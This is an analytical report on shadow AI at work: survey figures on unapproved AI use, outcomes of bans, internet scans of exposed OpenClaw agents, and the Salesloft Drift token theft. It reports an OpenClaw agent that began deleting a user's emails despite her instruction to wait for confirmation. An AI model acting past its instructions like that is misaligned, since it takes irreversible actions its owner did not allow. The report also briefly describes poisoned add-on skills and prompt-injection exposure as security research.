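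Part of the difference comes from the wording. A tool may be unapproved because the employer has forbidden it or because nobody has decided whether to allow it. In 1Password's survey, 16% of employees outside IT and security believed their company had no AI policy, and another 11% didn't know what the policy was. Someone in either group could use an unapproved tool without breaking any rule they knew of.

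Wording can't fully explain the differences, though. PagerDuty counted only people who thought they were breaking a rule, which should produce a lower figure than BlackFog's broader question, but its figure is the highest of the four. Its survey was the latest and covered only large companies. The rate rose to 72% in those with 1,500 or more employees. Janke describes the 66% once as a share of all office professionals and once as a share of those who have used AI. If the second description is right, the share of all office professionals is lower.

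Lenovo's range of one-fifth to one-third may describe people whose employers don't give them AI tools or training, rather than people who break rules. HCAMag's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls* reports that 22% of employees in the survey said their employer supplied no AI tools, and that 31% of AI users said it provided no training. Those figures are close to the two ends of the range. The mix of countries probably matters less, since use of unapproved AI in 1Password's results varied only from 25% in the US to 30% in Singapore.

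All four sponsors sell workplace technology, and most present a product of theirs as a remedy. 1Password sells tools that control access to company applications. BlackFog (2025) used the 49% figure in its announcement of a product that detects shadow AI and stops data from leaving a device. Janke advises companies to direct employees' enthusiasm into "proven platforms" with governance and automation. This can affect how a sponsor interprets the numbers, though it doesn't make them false. In 1Password's survey, 94% of employees at firms with an AI policy said they followed it, including 37% who did so only "most of the time". The company concluded that the 37% "actively and knowingly disregard policy when it suits them", although some of them might have forgotten the policy once or twice.

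*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a paper on finding unauthorised agents on work computers, cites a much larger 2025 survey of 48,000 people worldwide, in which 44% admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies. That figure includes forbidden uses of approved tools, such as entering customer records into a company chatbot that isn't meant to hold them. Employees who used AI were more likely to use free public tools (70%) than ones their employer provided (42%). The surveys suggest that shadow AI is common in large organisations, but they don't show whether a particular firm should expect a quarter or two-thirds of its staff to use it.

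An academic survey asked people what they did with chatbots, but not whether that use was approved. In *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, Grosse and Ebert (2025) screened 3,270 UK adults in mid-2024 and surveyed 906 who used a chatbot at least once a week, 601 of them at work. Of those 601, 39% had given it text, documents or images that they hadn't created themselves, and 24% had let it access another program, such as a calendar (8%) or email (6%). Twelve percent had both shared such material and let the chatbot access another program, which could let a prompt injection reach a connected account.

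People were more careful with secrets. More than 92% of the work users said they never entered passwords, bank details or passport numbers. These are self-reports, and people may not notice when they disclose something sensitive, so the true figures could be worse.

The share of employees who connect AI to other programs has probably grown since 2024. In BlackFog's survey, 51% of employees had connected AI tools to other work systems without the IT department's approval or oversight. That is slightly more than the 49% who used unapproved tools, so some people had probably connected an approved tool without asking. Approving an AI tool is a separate decision from choosing which mailboxes and files it may reach, and for an agent the choice of access matters more.

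### Why they do it

When 1Password asked employees why they had downloaded applications without checking with IT, most of the answers concerned convenience and productivity, and very few said they didn't know they needed to ask. Knowing about the danger doesn't seem to prevent unsafe behavior either. Security professionals in the survey reported worse password habits than their less technical colleagues, such as reusing passwords or emailing them.

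Speed is the most common reason people give in surveys for using unapproved AI tools. In BlackFog's survey, 60% agreed that such tools were worth the security risks if they helped people work faster or meet deadlines. Wolters Kluwer (2026), which sells clinical AI, surveyed 518 care providers and administrators in hospitals and health systems. Among those with more than five years' experience who had used unapproved tools, 42% wanted a faster workflow, 29% were curious or experimenting, and 23% found that the tools worked better than the approved ones. A faster approved tool won't necessarily satisfy those who are curious.

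Interviews give a better idea of what an employee may lose by obeying a ban. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) reports interviews with blind and low-vision software professionals, some of whom worked for companies that prohibited generative AI. They felt they had to choose between using it secretly and being slower than their colleagues. Three used it on their own laptops rather than on company devices. The effort of obeying the same ban, *c*, can therefore differ greatly between colleagues, and it may be highest for someone who relies on AI to get around the barriers in ordinary software.

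Some employees have no approved AI tool, so they aren't turning down a workable, safer setup when they use an unapproved one. In Lenovo's survey, 22% of respondents had no AI tools from their employer. In BlackFog's, 63% thought it acceptable to use AI without IT oversight if the company provided no approved option.

Approval can also take longer than staff are willing to wait, as it did for the man who received his login after four months. *Shadow AI and the Limits of Institutional Agility* (Rader and Brownstein, 2026) argues that doctors are adopting generative AI faster than health systems can evaluate it. The law may also prevent a hospital from approving a tool. *Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care* (Petersson, Irgang and colleagues, 2026) points out that EU rules require AI tools for clinical purposes to pass an assessment that general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT haven't undergone.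 A doctor in Sweden who uses one to help treat a patient is therefore using an unauthorised tool, even if the hospital approves of it.

Employees who have an approved tool may still prefer one they already know. Janke reports that 89% of people who use AI for their job first used it outside work. Staying with a familiar product takes no extra effort, whereas the company's version may require a new sign-in and have fewer features. BlackFog found that 34% used free versions of tools their company had approved. These employees had apparently accepted their employer's choice of product but were using it outside the employer's account, without the privacy terms that usually come with a business subscription.

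Senior people are more willing to take the risk. In BlackFog's survey, 69% of presidents and C-level executives believed that speed mattered more than privacy or security, as did 66% of directors and senior vice presidents. Only 37% of administrative staff and 38% of junior executives agreed. These are opinions, and BlackFog doesn't state how many top executives it surveyed, but another survey found a similar gap in behavior. Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows* cites Cybernews research in which 59% of US employees used unapproved AI tools, compared with 93% of executives and senior managers.

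None of these surveys explains the gap. Executives may gain more from working quickly, or may expect less trouble if they are caught. Janke's figures fit the second explanation, since 81% of respondents, including 78% of senior leaders, thought their company applied its AI rules differently to leaders. Whatever its cause, the gap makes the problem harder to fix, because the people who decide whether to pay for a safer tool and whether to enforce the rules are often the ones who mind the risk least. Their staff may notice this too. In BlackFog's survey, 21% thought their employer would "turn a blind eye" to unapproved tools as long as the work was done on time.

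Discipline should discourage unapproved use, because the employee then bears some of the consequences. In PagerDuty's survey, 48% of the people who had used AI outside company policy said they had faced a warning or other formal consequence. But employees can also avoid punishment by hiding their use. In the same survey, 39% would rather use AI without telling anyone than disclose it and risk being told to stop. One participant in the study of blind and low-vision professionals was allowed to use AI but described the work to the employer only vaguely, fearing that details would lead to restrictions. The remedy Kirlappos and colleagues proposed depends on employees telling the security department which rules get in their way, and people who expect punishment have good reason to keep quiet.

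### Whether bans or approved tools reduce it

Samsung banned generative AI tools for its staff in 2023 after employees uploaded sensitive source code to a public chatbot, according to *Detecting Shadow AI*. Many other companies have restricted such tools, but it is hard to find out how their employees responded. *General practitioners' adoption of generative artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, a survey of 1,005 British family doctors, found higher use of generative AI among those whose employers had prohibited it. This doesn't show that bans increase use, because only 35 doctors reported a prohibition, and some employers may have introduced one because their doctors were already using AI.

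The best-measured ban is Italy's nationwide block of ChatGPT in 2023. People there could still reach it through a virtual private network (VPN), which can make a computer appear to be in another country, or through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) compared what happened with an estimate of what would have happened without the ban. Italian searches for VPNs rose, and so did the use of Tor bridges, entry points that are harder to block. Tor use had already increased on the first working day. Individual output fell but recovered fairly quickly.

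*Beyond Code* (2025), a study of software developers, also found that VPN searches rose during the ban and fell back when it ended. It estimated that Italian developers' productivity fell by 8.7% immediately after the ban began. So the ban deprived people of something useful, at least at first, and some of them looked for a way around it. Neither study counts how many succeeded. An employer can control a work laptop more tightly than a government controls the internet, but it has little control over employees' phones, so a workplace ban could be either harder or easier to evade than Italy's.

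The usual alternative is to give people an approved tool. According to IBM's *Four ways your organization can lower the security risk from shadow AI*, JPMorgan Chase restricted ChatGPT in 2023 and launched its own interface for AI models in August 2024. IBM gives no figures on whether unapproved use then fell. Providing a tool doesn't always end unapproved use. TechTarget's *With shadow AI, sometimes the cure is worse than the disease* reports research in which 79% of organisations officially provided AI services, while 53% of knowledge workers admitted using unapproved ones.

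The number of employees using personal AI accounts almost doubled in a year, even though their share of AI users fell, based on figures in the 2026 *Cloud and Threat Report* from Netskope, which sells software that monitors and controls company internet traffic. The share of AI users with personal accounts fell from 78% to 47%, and the share with accounts managed by their employer rose from 25% to 62%. But the number of AI users in the average organisation tripled over the same period. At a company that grew from 100 AI users to 300, the number with personal accounts would have risen from 78 to 141.

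The European figures are easier to interpret, because Help Net Security's *European AI adoption hits 99% with regulated data driving most policy violations* also reports Netskope's estimate of the share of people who use AI, which rose from 35% to 65%. Among AI users, the share using personal accounts fell from 79% to 43%, and the share using managed accounts rose from 28% to 72%. Multiplying the share of people who use AI by the share of users with each account type gives the number for every 100 people at work.

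| Per 100 people | A year earlier | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI | 35 | 65 |
| Use a personal AI account | 28 | 28 |
| Use an account managed by the employer | 10 | 47 |

On this reading, the growth in AI use was in employers' accounts, while about as many people as before still used personal ones. At least ten in every 100 must have used both. The employers' accounts may still have helped, because personal use might have grown a great deal without them. Netskope didn't compare similar companies with and without managed accounts, so its figures can't show whether they did. Some employers also allow personal accounts, so using one doesn't always break a rule.

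Netskope also describes blocking as very effective, citing a year in which the number of AI applications it tracks grew from 317 to more than 1,600 while the average organisation went from using six to using eight. However, most of the new applications might have attracted few users even without a block, and an employee who switches to a private phone no longer appears in the company's records.

The largest claimed reduction in unapproved AI use comes from a single customer of a company that sells AI controls. Aona's *How an Australian healthcare organisation cut Shadow AI prompts by 92.8%* describes an unnamed organisation whose staff kept using other tools even though it had approved Microsoft Copilot. Aona installed a browser extension that blocked unapproved tools and directed people to Copilot. Thirty days later, prompts to unapproved tools had fallen from 446 to 32, and the number of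 unapproved tools in use had fallen from seven to two.

Aona's account is plausible, because the extension made the unapproved tools harder to use and pointed people to an easy replacement. But Aona chose which customer to write about, had no comparison group, and introduced the block and the redirection together, so nobody can tell which worked. It counted only prompts in browsers with the extension, so it would have missed any staff who switched to their phones. Such figures for workplaces come only from companies that sell the controls. A more convincing test would be to give an approved tool to some teams before others, and survey all of them anonymously about what they used on any device.

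### How much harm has followed

Interviews can explain why people work around a rule, and surveys can roughly estimate how many do, but neither measures the damage. An employee who pastes customer notes into a public chatbot usually never finds out whether it caused any harm. Netskope's monitoring doesn't measure the damage either. It recorded an average of 223 cases a month per organisation in which people sent data to AI applications in violation of policy, but most of these may have led to nothing. Half of the organisations had no enforceable data-protection policy for AI applications, so similar disclosures there would have gone uncounted. Grosse and Ebert caution that risky behaviour doesn't translate directly into actual risk, and they cite research suggesting that successful attacks were still rare.

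The most widely quoted estimate of harm comes from IBM's 2025 study of data breaches. According to *Detecting Shadow AI*, one in five of the organisations studied had suffered a breach due to shadow AI, and those with high levels of shadow AI paid on average $670,000 more per breach. Journal of Accountancy instead describes the $670,000 as the extra cost of a breach that shadow AI caused. The first version compares organisations, and those with a lot of shadow AI may also have weaker security in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show that the AI tools caused the extra cost.

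The estimate also omits the probability, *p*, that an employee's use of an unapproved tool leads to a breach. An employer needs *p* to judge a rule. If *p* is tiny, a rule against public chatbots uses up employees' willingness to comply, which the firm could have used to protect customer files. If an employee has connected an agent that can read and send the company's email, both *p* and the loss from a breach could be much larger, and surveys that count chatbots and agents together can't measure the difference.

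## OpenClaw and the personal agents that followed

Estimates of shadow AI depend largely on what employees are willing to admit. The use of OpenClaw, a personal agent that spread rapidly from January 2026, was easier to observe. Thousands of owners put their agent's control page on the public internet, where security companies could count the pages directly.

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, built the agent as a weekend project and gave it away. He first called it Clawdbot, a pun on Anthropic's Claude models. After Anthropic raised trademark concerns, he renamed it Moltbot on 27 January, and it became OpenClaw three days later. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* reports that the number of running copies visible on the internet rose from about 1,000 to more than 21,000 in under a week.

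### What it offered, and what its makers warned

OpenClaw ran on a computer its owner controlled, whereas an assistant that runs on its maker's servers can do only what the maker allows. It could read and change files, run commands, browse the web and act through any account the owner connected. The owner could message it on WhatsApp or Slack, as they would a colleague. In *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, an analysis for the security company Bitsight, Cruz imagines a Monday morning when the agent reports that it has cleared space on a server, answered some personal emails and booked a table for dinner.

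Ben Seri, co-founder of the security company Zafran, thought OpenClaw's appeal was its lack of restrictions. "The only rule is that it has no rules," he told Goldman (2026), in *OpenClaw is the bad boy of AI agents*. Cruz notes that without access to mail, files or other services, OpenClaw did little more than an ordinary chatbot. For its owners, much of the effort cost *c* of a cautious setup was therefore lost function rather than time.

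To install the software, the owner put it on an old laptop, a small home computer or a rented server, then connected it to a language model. The owner could connect mail, calendars and smart-home devices later.

OpenClaw's users were warned of the danger. The installer displayed a security warning during setup, and Steinberger wrote that "most non-techies should not install this" and that the software wasn't finished. OpenClaw's documentation said that no setup was "perfectly secure" and advised owners to start with the smallest access that worked. But by default, the agent ran commands on its owner's computer without asking for approval, which the same documentation called an intentional choice about the user experience.

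### Why owners put the control page online

The control page is a web page where the owner instructs the agent and changes its settings. During setup, the owner chose whether the page would accept connections only from the computer it ran on, from any network, or only through a VPN (a private link between the owner's devices). The VPN was the safest way to use the page from another device, but it took extra work to set up and maintain.

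Cruz believes that many owners wanted to open the page from anywhere, so they rented a cloud server and let it accept connections from the whole internet. Online influencers recommended cloud servers even while warning viewers that there were "absolutely no guardrails". OpenClaw blocked owners who tried to open the page from outside and showed an error message, which recommended a VPN but also named a setting that relaxed the check. Changing that setting was much less work than learning to run a VPN. Other owners placed a second web server in front of OpenClaw, which could make visitors from the internet look like local ones and leave the page with no sign-in.

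This account of owners' motives is based on how the software behaved and the workarounds Cruz observed, because he didn't interview owners. eSecurity Planet's *OpenClaw’s Rapid Rise Exposes Thousands of AI Agents to the Public Internet* also attributes the exposure to convenience. That explanation is plausible, though the convenience was small. Owners could already reach the agent from their phones through a messaging app, so opening the page to everyone mostly just let them use a browser too. A VPN would also have let them do that, though with more trouble, so these were unsafe deployments.

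### What the scans counted

Censys, which scans the internet for connected systems, published the first large count of exposed OpenClaw systems, and Bitsight published another within days. On 9 February the security-rating company SecurityScorecard released a third, which SiliconANGLE's *Tens of thousands of OpenClaw systems exposed by misconfigurations and known exploits* (2026) and Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* both reported. Two much larger figures appeared later in Constantinescu's *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* (2026) and in *ASTELD* (2026), a paper that proposes a way of classifying agents and uses OpenClaw as its example.

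| Source | Date in 2026 | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | 31 January | Pages titled with either of the agent's two earlier names | 21,639 |
| Cruz (Bitsight) | 27 January to 8 February | Different instances seen at least once in daily scans of OpenClaw's usual port | Over 30,000 |
| SecurityScorecard, reported by Infosecurity Magazine | 9 February | Internet addresses with exposed control pages, and the instances at those addresses | 28,663 addresses, 40,214 instances |
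| Constantinescu | 12 February | Internet-facing instances | Over 135,000 |
| *ASTELD*, citing other reports | Late March | Internet-facing instances in "live checks" | About 500,000 |

These figures don't form a single growth curve. Censys searched for the two old names a day after the second renaming, so it would have missed pages that already carried the new name. Bitsight's total is cumulative, so it includes instances that someone ran for only an afternoon. It also covers only one port, the numbered channel on which OpenClaw normally accepts connections.

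Changes in method probably explain part of the later increase. Techzine reports that SecurityScorecard's first search, by page title, found 24,034 instances, and that the total had passed 40,000 by the time the report was complete. The finished study also matched site icons and security certificates, which would raise the count even without new installations. Constantinescu describes 135,000 as a sharp jump from counts reported the same day, and new installations are unlikely to explain most of that jump.

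An instance is reachable if an outsider can load its control page, even if that page shows only a password prompt. It is vulnerable if it runs software with a known flaw, and compromised if someone else has got in. SecurityScorecard's most quoted result, that 63% of deployments were exploitable, refers to vulnerable instances.

Even the 63% figure is hard to reconcile with the other numbers. SiliconANGLE reports that 12,812 instances had flaws that could let an attacker run commands on the machine. That is 32% of the 40,214 instances, or 45% of the 28,663 addresses. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface*, a post from later the same week, puts the vulnerable share at 35.4%. The 63% must have come from a broader test or a smaller total, so about a third is the safer estimate.

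There is less evidence of actual break-ins. SecurityScorecard matched 549 exposed instances, about 1.4% of the total, to earlier breach activity. OpenClaw may not have caused that activity, because a match only shows that it involved the same address. On the other hand, breach records miss thefts that nobody noticed. Cruz quotes researchers who set up a decoy instance and saw attackers begin probing it within minutes. MITRE (2026), a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, describes a researcher who found hundreds of exposed control pages in January and obtained credentials for connected applications.

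### Whether the page was open by default

Sources disagree about whether the page was open from the start, which would make the project more responsible than the owners for its exposure. SiliconANGLE and Techzine, both reporting SecurityScorecard's research, wrote that OpenClaw accepted connections from every network unless the owner restricted it. Censys wrote that it listened only on the owner's own machine.

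Each description fits one way of installing OpenClaw. *Security*, part of the project's current documentation, states that a regular installation accepts only local connections, while container images accept outside ones. A container packages a program with everything it needs to run, and people often use one on a rented server. *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis (Feb 2026)*, an unofficial review of the code from early February, found the same difference. Anyone who did a regular installation on a laptop therefore had a page closed to outside connections until they opened it, but someone who used the container version on a cloud server might not have.

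Even in a container, the page isn't necessarily public. According to OpenClaw's *Network exposure*, whether outsiders can reach it also depends on how the owner has connected the container to the network. The unofficial review notes that 78% of the instances SecurityScorecard found still carried one of the two earlier names, and that these older versions may have had looser settings than the code it examined.

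### How many instances had no password

*Here's why it's prudent for OpenClaw users to assume compromise* (2026) reports that 63% of 135,000 exposed instances had no authentication, meaning that they required neither a password nor a token, a long code that serves the same purpose. It attributes the figure to Blink, which had analysed a newly patched flaw in April. The figure is doubtful because SecurityScorecard had already published 63% as the share of *exploitable* deployments. Someone may have applied that percentage to the larger total and mistaken it for the share without authentication.

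ClawDocs' *Security Hardening*, an unofficial guide, reports a still higher figure, with critical "authentication bypasses" in 93.4% of 42,665 instances. A bypass is a flaw that lets an attacker get around a sign-in check. Instances with passwords can have one too, so this percentage doesn't measure how many had no password either.

Censys examined the pages and found that most required a token. This is better evidence than either percentage, though it dates from the end of January and gives no exact share. Owners could switch authentication off completely until the first version called OpenClaw removed that option, but Cruz found that people were still installing Moltbot afterwards. Most of SecurityScorecard's instances may therefore have run versions that allowed open pages, but nobody has shown how many owners had open pages.

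Requiring a password also added less security than it could have. When Cruz tested OpenClaw, it accepted the single letter "a", so an owner in a hurry could set a password that gave almost no protection.

### Malicious add-ons and a deleted inbox

Users could extend OpenClaw with "skills", add-ons that other people wrote and shared on a public site. Some were malware. Fortune (2026) reported that researchers had found 14 skills, all uploaded within days, that posed as cryptocurrency trading tools and infected the computers of people who installed them. Criminals also exploited OpenClaw's name changes. Cruz lists lookalike web addresses and a copied code repository, and describes how strangers seized Steinberger's accounts within seconds while he was renaming them.

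Ordinary owners had trouble judging the quality of a skill, which is another case of the lemons problem. The download count was one of the few signs of quality available, and it was easy to fake. In a demonstration that MITRE describes, a researcher published a poisoned skill and exploited weaknesses in the site to make it look trustworthy. The skill appeared to gain more than 4,000 downloads in an hour, but because of this manipulation the count doesn't measure the number of victims.

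One widely discussed accident involved no attacker. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, described on X how she had asked OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she confirmed. It began deleting them anyway. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it. The same setup had worked well on a small test inbox. By her account, her real inbox was so large that the software condensed the conversation to make room and lost her instruction to wait.

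Yue knew far more about how agents fail than most owners do, so ignorance is a poor explanation. Her test had falsely reassured her, because the failure appeared only at a larger scale. She had also relied on an instruction in the conversation, which the model could lose, instead of a permission prompt. A prompt enforced by the surrounding software would have paused the first deletion whatever the model remembered.

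### What changed, and whether exposure fell

OpenClaw gradually took over work that it had once left to owners. According to *Network exposure*, it now refuses outside connections unless the owner has configured authentication, and setup generates a token automatically. It rejects blank passwords, and a built-in audit warns about short ones. The project has also disabled a setting that turned off the check on which device was connecting. With a generated token, the owner gets a strong credential without inventing or typing one, so *c* for that protection is close to zero.

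Other defaults changed less. Container images still accept outside connections, which the project describes as deliberate. An earlier edition of the documentation defended running commands without approval as suitable for an owner who trusts their own agent. (The unofficial review of the February code stated that commands needed approval by default, but both that documentation and MITRE's investigation say otherwise.)

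Outside bodies mostly issued advice. Techzine reports a warning from Belgium's national cybersecurity centre, and Cruz cites the research firm Gartner, which told businesses that the agent carried "unacceptable cybersecurity risk". In 404 Media's *Silicon Valley's Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws*, security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly told owners, "Don't give the agent access to everything just because it's convenient." Owners had already received much the same advice from Steinberger and in the installer. Herley would not have expected repeating it to help, because the safer setup still took just as much effort.

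None of the counts shows exposure falling. SecurityScorecard noted that the number of systems with a newly found weakness usually peaks in the first scan and then falls as owners install patches, but that the count for OpenClaw kept rising as more people adopted it. *ASTELD*'s figure for late March is more than twelve times SecurityScorecard's for early February.

The number of vulnerable instances may have grown much less than the total did. *ASTELD* reports that more than 15,000 instances were open to a known remote takeover in late March, compared with 12,812 in February. If the two figures are comparable, most of the newer instances were running patched software, and the vulnerable share had dropped from about a third to about 3%. One possible explanation is that new versions were safer by default and early adopters didn't update. But the figures come from different scans, and *ASTELD*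 took its numbers from other reports. Patched instances can also become vulnerable again when new flaws are found. In April the project fixed another serious flaw two days before it was formally added to the public list of vulnerabilities, which gave attackers who noticed the fix a head start on owners who rely on that list.

### Whether Muse and Dots drew the demand away

Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots offer much of what people wanted from OpenClaw, without the installation. Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through the accounts a user connects. OpenAI launched it in September for customers on its more expensive plans and opened it to $20-a-month subscribers on 2 December, as Fortune reported that month in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*.

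A hosted agent removes several of the choices that OpenClaw's owners got wrong. The company runs the servers, so users have no control page to leave open, and the company can patch every copy at once. Muse's virtual machine and reviewing agent are built in. In each case the safer option is also less work for the user, unlike OpenClaw's VPN.

Hosting doesn't reduce the access an agent needs. Hed Kovetz, a cybersecurity expert, told CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?* that he would love the help but doesn't trust Muse or Dots with his email, bank details or health records. He worries that someone could take advantage of the agents or that they might exceed their instructions, and he thinks their makers rushed them to market. Hosting also concentrates risk, because a flaw in Muse could affect millions of people on the same day, while a badly configured OpenClaw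 endangers its owner and the people they deal with.

Muse had more than 3 million weekly users within weeks of its launch, several times the largest count of reachable OpenClaw instances. These figures don't show that Muse took OpenClaw's users, because an instance isn't a person, scans miss the copies that owners kept private, and the last large count came about five months before Muse appeared. Many of Muse's users would probably never have rented a server or connected a language model to anything. The hosted agents seem more likely to have attracted a new and larger group of users than to have drawn hobbyists away from OpenClaw, whose appeal was partly its lack of limits. Finding out would require asking OpenClaw's owners whether they had switched.

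### What people say they would delegate

People adopted these agents while telling pollsters they didn't trust them. *US consumers embrace AI agents but fear money risk* (Bacudo, 2026) reports a survey of 2,026 US adults by SEON, which sells fraud prevention. In the survey, 68% said they used an agent for a personal task at least once a week, but half were uncomfortable with an agent using their credit card, even for a purchase they had requested. Only 15% would share financial information with an agent, and 32% would share nothing.

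That last figure can't refer to agents as this report defines them. It would mean about 180 million American adults, roughly 60 times the number of people who used Muse weekly soon after its launch. Most respondents were probably thinking of chatbots, which makes their caution about money less surprising, since they had never needed to give one a payment card.

Rapid adoption is also possible when only a small share of people are willing. Fifteen percent of American adults is about 40 million people, four times the number who set up Muse in the US and Canada in its first month and a half. The early users could all have come from this willing minority. Younger adults were more willing to share financial details, at 23% of millennials against 4% of baby boomers, so the average obscures a large potential market. *Should you trust new AI agents with your money and data?* (Bisaha and Ruwitch,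 2026) notes that technology companies want agents to become the new way to shop. They can make considerable progress towards that goal before they need to persuade sceptics.

Between April and July 2026, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI before (*What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, 2026). The researchers wrote 45 tasks in nine areas of life, such as travel, communication and personal finance. Each participant was given one randomly chosen task from each area and rated how much of it they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it, from 0 (none) to 4 (all).

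| Area | Average amount to delegate (0–4) | Would delegate everything | Would delegate nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 | 21.1% | 10.4% |
| Personal finance | 2.07 | 17.0% | 18.7% |
| Mental health and emotional support | 1.51 | 10.0% | 31.8% |

Personal finance and mental health tied for the highest concern about privacy, but participants were much more willing to delegate finance. Nearly as many would hand over an entire financial task as would hand over none of it, which again suggests that average distrust is a poor predictor of how many people will adopt agents.

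Wheeler and colleagues then estimated how each attitude related to delegation while holding the others constant. A one-point rise in trust in the agent, on a five-point scale, was associated with a 0.47-point rise in how much people would delegate. Prior use of AI for the task was associated with a 0.16-point rise, and each extra point of expected savings with a 0.07-point rise. The estimate for privacy concern was 0.003, too small to distinguish from zero.

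The result suggests that people who trust an agent will often delegate to it even when they are uneasy about privacy. If so, unease alone won't lead many owners to limit what the agent can access. Privacy concerns may still reduce delegation by lowering trust, but a model that holds trust constant removes that part of the effect. The participants were also unusually favorable to AI, with 62% positive about it overall, and they were judging imaginary agents.

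Participants also described in their own words how they wanted the AI to do each task. Wheeler and colleagues emphasise a wish for "bounded autonomy", in which the agent does most of the work and the person makes the final decision. One participant wanted it to find appointment times but ask before booking. However, only 8.8% of the usable answers explicitly mentioned reviewing, approving or overriding what the AI did. When the Radial surveys asked directly about purchases, 53% wanted to approve each one. People seem to value approval when asked about it, but mention it much less often unprompted. A product that provides this protection only when users ask for it will probably protect few of them.

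Among SEON's respondents with an opinion, 65% said the company behind an agent should take responsibility if the agent completed a fraudulent transaction, and 14% said they themselves should. People who expect the company to pay will see their private share of the loss, *s*, as small, so they have less reason to spend an evening restricting the agent's access. When asked what would increase their trust, half chose human support when something goes wrong and 42% chose the ability to reverse mistakes, both of which mostly require work from the vendor.

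## Firms that gave a chat agent access to customer records

Many of OpenClaw's early users were hobbyists with nobody to check their setup. Companies usually review a product before connecting it to customer records, but in August 2025 a thief used one widely approved connection to copy records from companies around the world. The connection linked Drift, an AI chat agent for business websites, to Salesforce, where many companies keep customer contacts, sales and support requests. According to The Record, Salesloft, a maker of sales software, had acquired Drift the year before.

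A thief broke into Salesloft's systems and stole the credentials that its chat agent, Drift, used to enter other companies' accounts. The thief didn't have to trick the agent into misbehaving. An agent that reads mail or pays bills needs the same kind of credentials, so its owner can suffer the same loss even if the model behaves well.

### One approval and no further interruptions

An access token is a string of letters and numbers that lets one program enter an account in another without a password. To connect Drift to Salesforce, an administrator clicked a button in Drift's settings, signed in to Salesforce and authorised the connection. The instructions on Salesloft's *Trust Center* suggest waiting about a minute for it to work. Salesforce then gave Drift its tokens, and Drift sent an access token with each request. These systems often also issue a refresh token, which the program uses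 to get a new access token when the old one expires, so the connection can run for months without anyone signing in again.

Unlike a shared password, a token lets a company cut off one user without disturbing anyone else's login, and the company can often limit what the token allows. But someone has to work out those limits, and a token that is too narrow or expires too soon may stop the chat agent from passing on sales enquiries. A broad, long-lived token avoids both problems, though it also works for anyone who steals it unless the company adds a restriction.

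### What the thief took

*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google's report on the incident, dates the theft from 8 August to at least 18 August. The thief copied records of customer accounts, users, sales opportunities and support cases, then searched them for passwords and keys to other services. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled Drift's tokens on 20 August.

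Salesloft initially said that the incident had affected only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce. On 28 August Google reported that the thief had also used Drift's email connection to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts, and advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. This is the best available count of targets, but not all of them lost data. CyberScoop's *Security leaders at Okta and Zscaler share lessons from Salesloft Drift attacks* reports that nearly 40 companies, including more than 20 security vendors, had publicly said they were affected. A hacking group called ShinyHunters later claimed 1.5 billion records from 760 companies, according to TechRadar. In September, a Google analyst had told Krebs on Security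 (2025) that no compelling evidence yet tied the group to the theft. Bloomberg's *Salesforce Tells Clients It Won’t Pay Hackers for Extortion* (2025) reports that by October Salesforce considered the group's threat to publish stolen data credible, but told customers it wouldn't pay a ransom.

The internet services company Cloudflare (2025) published the most detailed account from a victim. It had used Drift so that website visitors could contact it. The thief entered Cloudflare's Salesforce system on 12 August and returned over several days to study it. On 17 August the thief made the main copy, taking the text of customers' support cases in just over three minutes. Customers sometimes paste keys or passwords into such messages, and Cloudflare found 104 tokens for its own services in the stolen text. It replaced them all and saw no sign of misuse.

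### Who could have narrowed the connection

The companies that used Drift had set it up in different ways, and their results differed accordingly.

| Company | How it had set up Drift | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | Connected to Salesforce | Thief copied the text of support cases |
| Zscaler | Stopped using Drift in July but left its token active | Thief took customer contact details, licensing information and some support text |
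| Elastic | Used Drift's email connection | One email account exposed, Salesforce unaffected |
| Okta | Connected to Salesforce, but only from approved internet addresses | Attempts to use the stolen token failed |
| Sophos | Used Drift without a direct connection to Salesforce | Salesforce unaffected |

The table relies on what the companies chose to disclose, including notices from Elastic and Sophos (2025). Comparing Okta and Zscaler is still informative, because the same thief attacked both with tokens stolen from the same supplier. Salesforce let customers restrict the IP addresses from which a connected product could sign in, and Salesloft supplied a list of the addresses Drift used. Customers could therefore have used a safer setup, and those that left the restriction off deployed an approved product unsafely.

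Zscaler's case shows how a connection can stay active after it is no longer needed. Its security chief, Sam Curry, told CyberScoop that the company had planned to retire the token by the end of August, after checking that nothing still used it. Waiting avoided an interruption but left the token active at the time of the theft. According to the Sophos notice, Secureworks, which Sophos had acquired, had shut down its Drift account and every associated connection in April.

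Salesloft could also have protected the tokens better, and Salesforce could have made restricted connections the default. Both had an incentive to avoid such an incident, and this one disrupted Salesloft's own business. Salesloft took Drift offline from 5 to 16 September. Salesforce also disconnected Salesloft's main product as a precaution, although investigators had found no sign of malicious activity in it. The product's users temporarily lost functions such as importing Salesforce records.

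### Who bore the loss

Cloudflare accepted responsibility for its choice of tools and apologised to its customers. It also urged them to replace any credentials they had sent to its support staff. The customers therefore had to do some of the clean-up, though they had no say in whether Cloudflare connected Drift or how much data Drift could read.

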